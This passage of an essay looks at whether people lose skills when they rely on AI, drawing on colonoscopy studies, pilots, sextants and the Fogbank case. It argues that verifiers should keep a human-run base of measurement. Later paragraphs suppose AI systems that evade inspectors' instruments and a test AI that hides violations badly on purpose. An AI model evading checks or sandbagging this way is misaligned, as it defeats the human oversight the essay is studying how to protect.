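People can lose a skill while they still have the instruments. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. In the three months before this, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4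 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. If an inspector who caught half of all violations got worse by the same proportion, a clean inspection would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.65 instead of 2.

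The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine nearly twice as many patients from the waiting list. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period, a smaller share than before they had any AI. Such tools usually raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything.

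A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
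| Experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that only the improvement among less experienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any deskilling might wear off. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest change.

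A Japanese study also found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described this as reassuring. But doctors might have improved over those years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. It is too early to say that AI makes doctors worse at working without it.

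### Pilots and sextants

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues switched off the automation for 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument.

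The sample was small, but it suggests verifiers should worry more about judgment than about the ability to operate equipment. An inspector might remember how to point a detector at a container but not notice that the reading made no sense.

An institution can also drop a skill deliberately and later decide that was a mistake. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring officers to learn celestial navigation in the late 1990s because GPS was easier and far more accurate. It brought back basic lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. With a sextant, an almanac printed in advance and a good clock, a navigator can usually find a ship's position to within a mile or two. A clock error of four seconds can shift the result by a nautical mile. But a counterparty can't change the positions of the stars, and the method is accurate enough to reveal that a GPS receiver is off by 50 miles.

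The Navy could recover the skill fairly easily because other people had kept it. The US Merchant Marine Academy, for example, had never stopped teaching it.

### What the manuals leave out

Some skills are harder to recover from books. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully write down. The designers had computer models of their weapons, but the models left things out, and it took years of working with experienced colleagues to learn which omissions mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, this judgment would die with the designers. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them would have to redo much of the work.

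In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but it still took the Soviets until 1949 to test a copy. The example also shows the limits of the argument, because four years is not very long and a country that knows something can be done has a large advantage over the first country to try it.

The United States later lost some of this knowledge itself. It had stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, by about 1990. When it needed more a decade later, few of the original workers remained and the records were incomplete. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material didn't come out right. They eventually discovered that the old method had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, and that modern suppliers removed it. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down.

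A verifier therefore can't put instruments and manuals in a vault and expect strangers to use them in 40 years. Some people have to keep making measurements, repairing the equipment and training their replacements.

### Is it worth protecting?

One reason to keep a trusted base is that it costs little. The West Virginia tests cost less than $100,000 and exposed a fraud that has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Even occasional checks can deter cheating. Suppose a counterparty gains *G* from each illegal drone and loses *L* if humans catch it. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 50 times *G*, a 2 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. This assumes that humans could still impose that loss.

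A base of science and measurement that people can run themselves would also limit how much a counterparty could lie. A counterparty that controlled every instrument could report any wing length it liked. If people sometimes took their own tape measures to the drones, it would have to keep large drones out of their reach to protect a false report. An honest counterparty would benefit too, because it would be less likely to lose its licence for lack of evidence.

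Sceptics can reply that people won't maintain such a base when it puts them at a disadvantage. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients when they used AI. A hospital that made them practise without it would probably miss more polyps, and patients would have good reason to object. A laboratory that did its own chemistry by hand would publish less than its rivals and might lose its funding. The Navy gave up the sextant for similar reasons, though nobody was trying to deceive it.

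This is a strong objection to asking everyone to work without AI, but a base needs only a few specialists, whom governments could pay as they pay fire brigades. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, where a missed polyp harms nobody. It is less certain that governments would keep paying after 30 years without a violation.

A more serious objection is that the science could become too advanced for people to interpret. A physicist in 1900 could have detected the radiation from a lump of plutonium, but would have had no idea that it could destroy a city. People might likewise measure everything in a future factory correctly and still not recognise a weapon. Pesce thinks tools and weaker AI models could help people understand more, but that people would have to check or trust each one.

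Negotiators can avoid some of this problem by basing agreements on things people can measure. The INF Treaty's inspectors could tell two missiles apart by a difference of 20 centimetres in one stage. People who couldn't follow the counterparty's engineering could still understand a limit on wingspan, weight or electricity use. But a measurable limit may not cover what people fear, since a drone with a two-metre wingspan could carry a more dangerous payload than one with a four-metre wingspan.

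The counterparty would also know which instruments people had. Volkswagen's software could recognise only the official emissions test, but a more capable system might have noticed the extra weight of the analyser during road tests and cut emissions then too. A cheat who knows that inspectors will measure a wing can't make it any shorter, but can take it out through another exit or break a different part of the agreement. Inspectors can still choose places and times by rolling dice and build new instruments in private, though this helps less as the counterparty gets better at guessing.

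The two sides could test much of this disagreement. An AI could help set up 100 mock plants, half of which break a rule, and do its best to hide the violations from a team of people who had only their own instruments and knowledge. Suppose the team raised the alarm at 60 per cent of the cheating plants and 10 per cent of the honest ones. A clean report would then be 2.25 times as likely from an honest plant as from a cheating one (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4). If that ratio held up against several generations of better AI, sceptics would have to concede that the gap in ability hadn't made human-run science and measurement useless. If detection fell to 12 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the ratio would be 1.02, and supporters would have to give up on those instruments. The test could overstate the team's ability if the AI deliberately hid the violations badly.

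Governments could test for loss of skill by asking inspectors to work without AI for a week every few months and recording what they missed. If performance fell but returned after some practice, a small standing team could retrain others in an emergency. If it took years to return, as with Fogbank, retraining would have to begin before an emergency.

Mathematicians' efforts to understand the Riemann proof may provide evidence about interpretation. They know the proof is correct and can read all of it. If they can explain its main ideas to one another within a few years, that would suggest that people can catch up with some of what AI discovers. If they still can't, sceptics could fairly ask how inspectors would cope with a factory whose owner was trying to confuse them.
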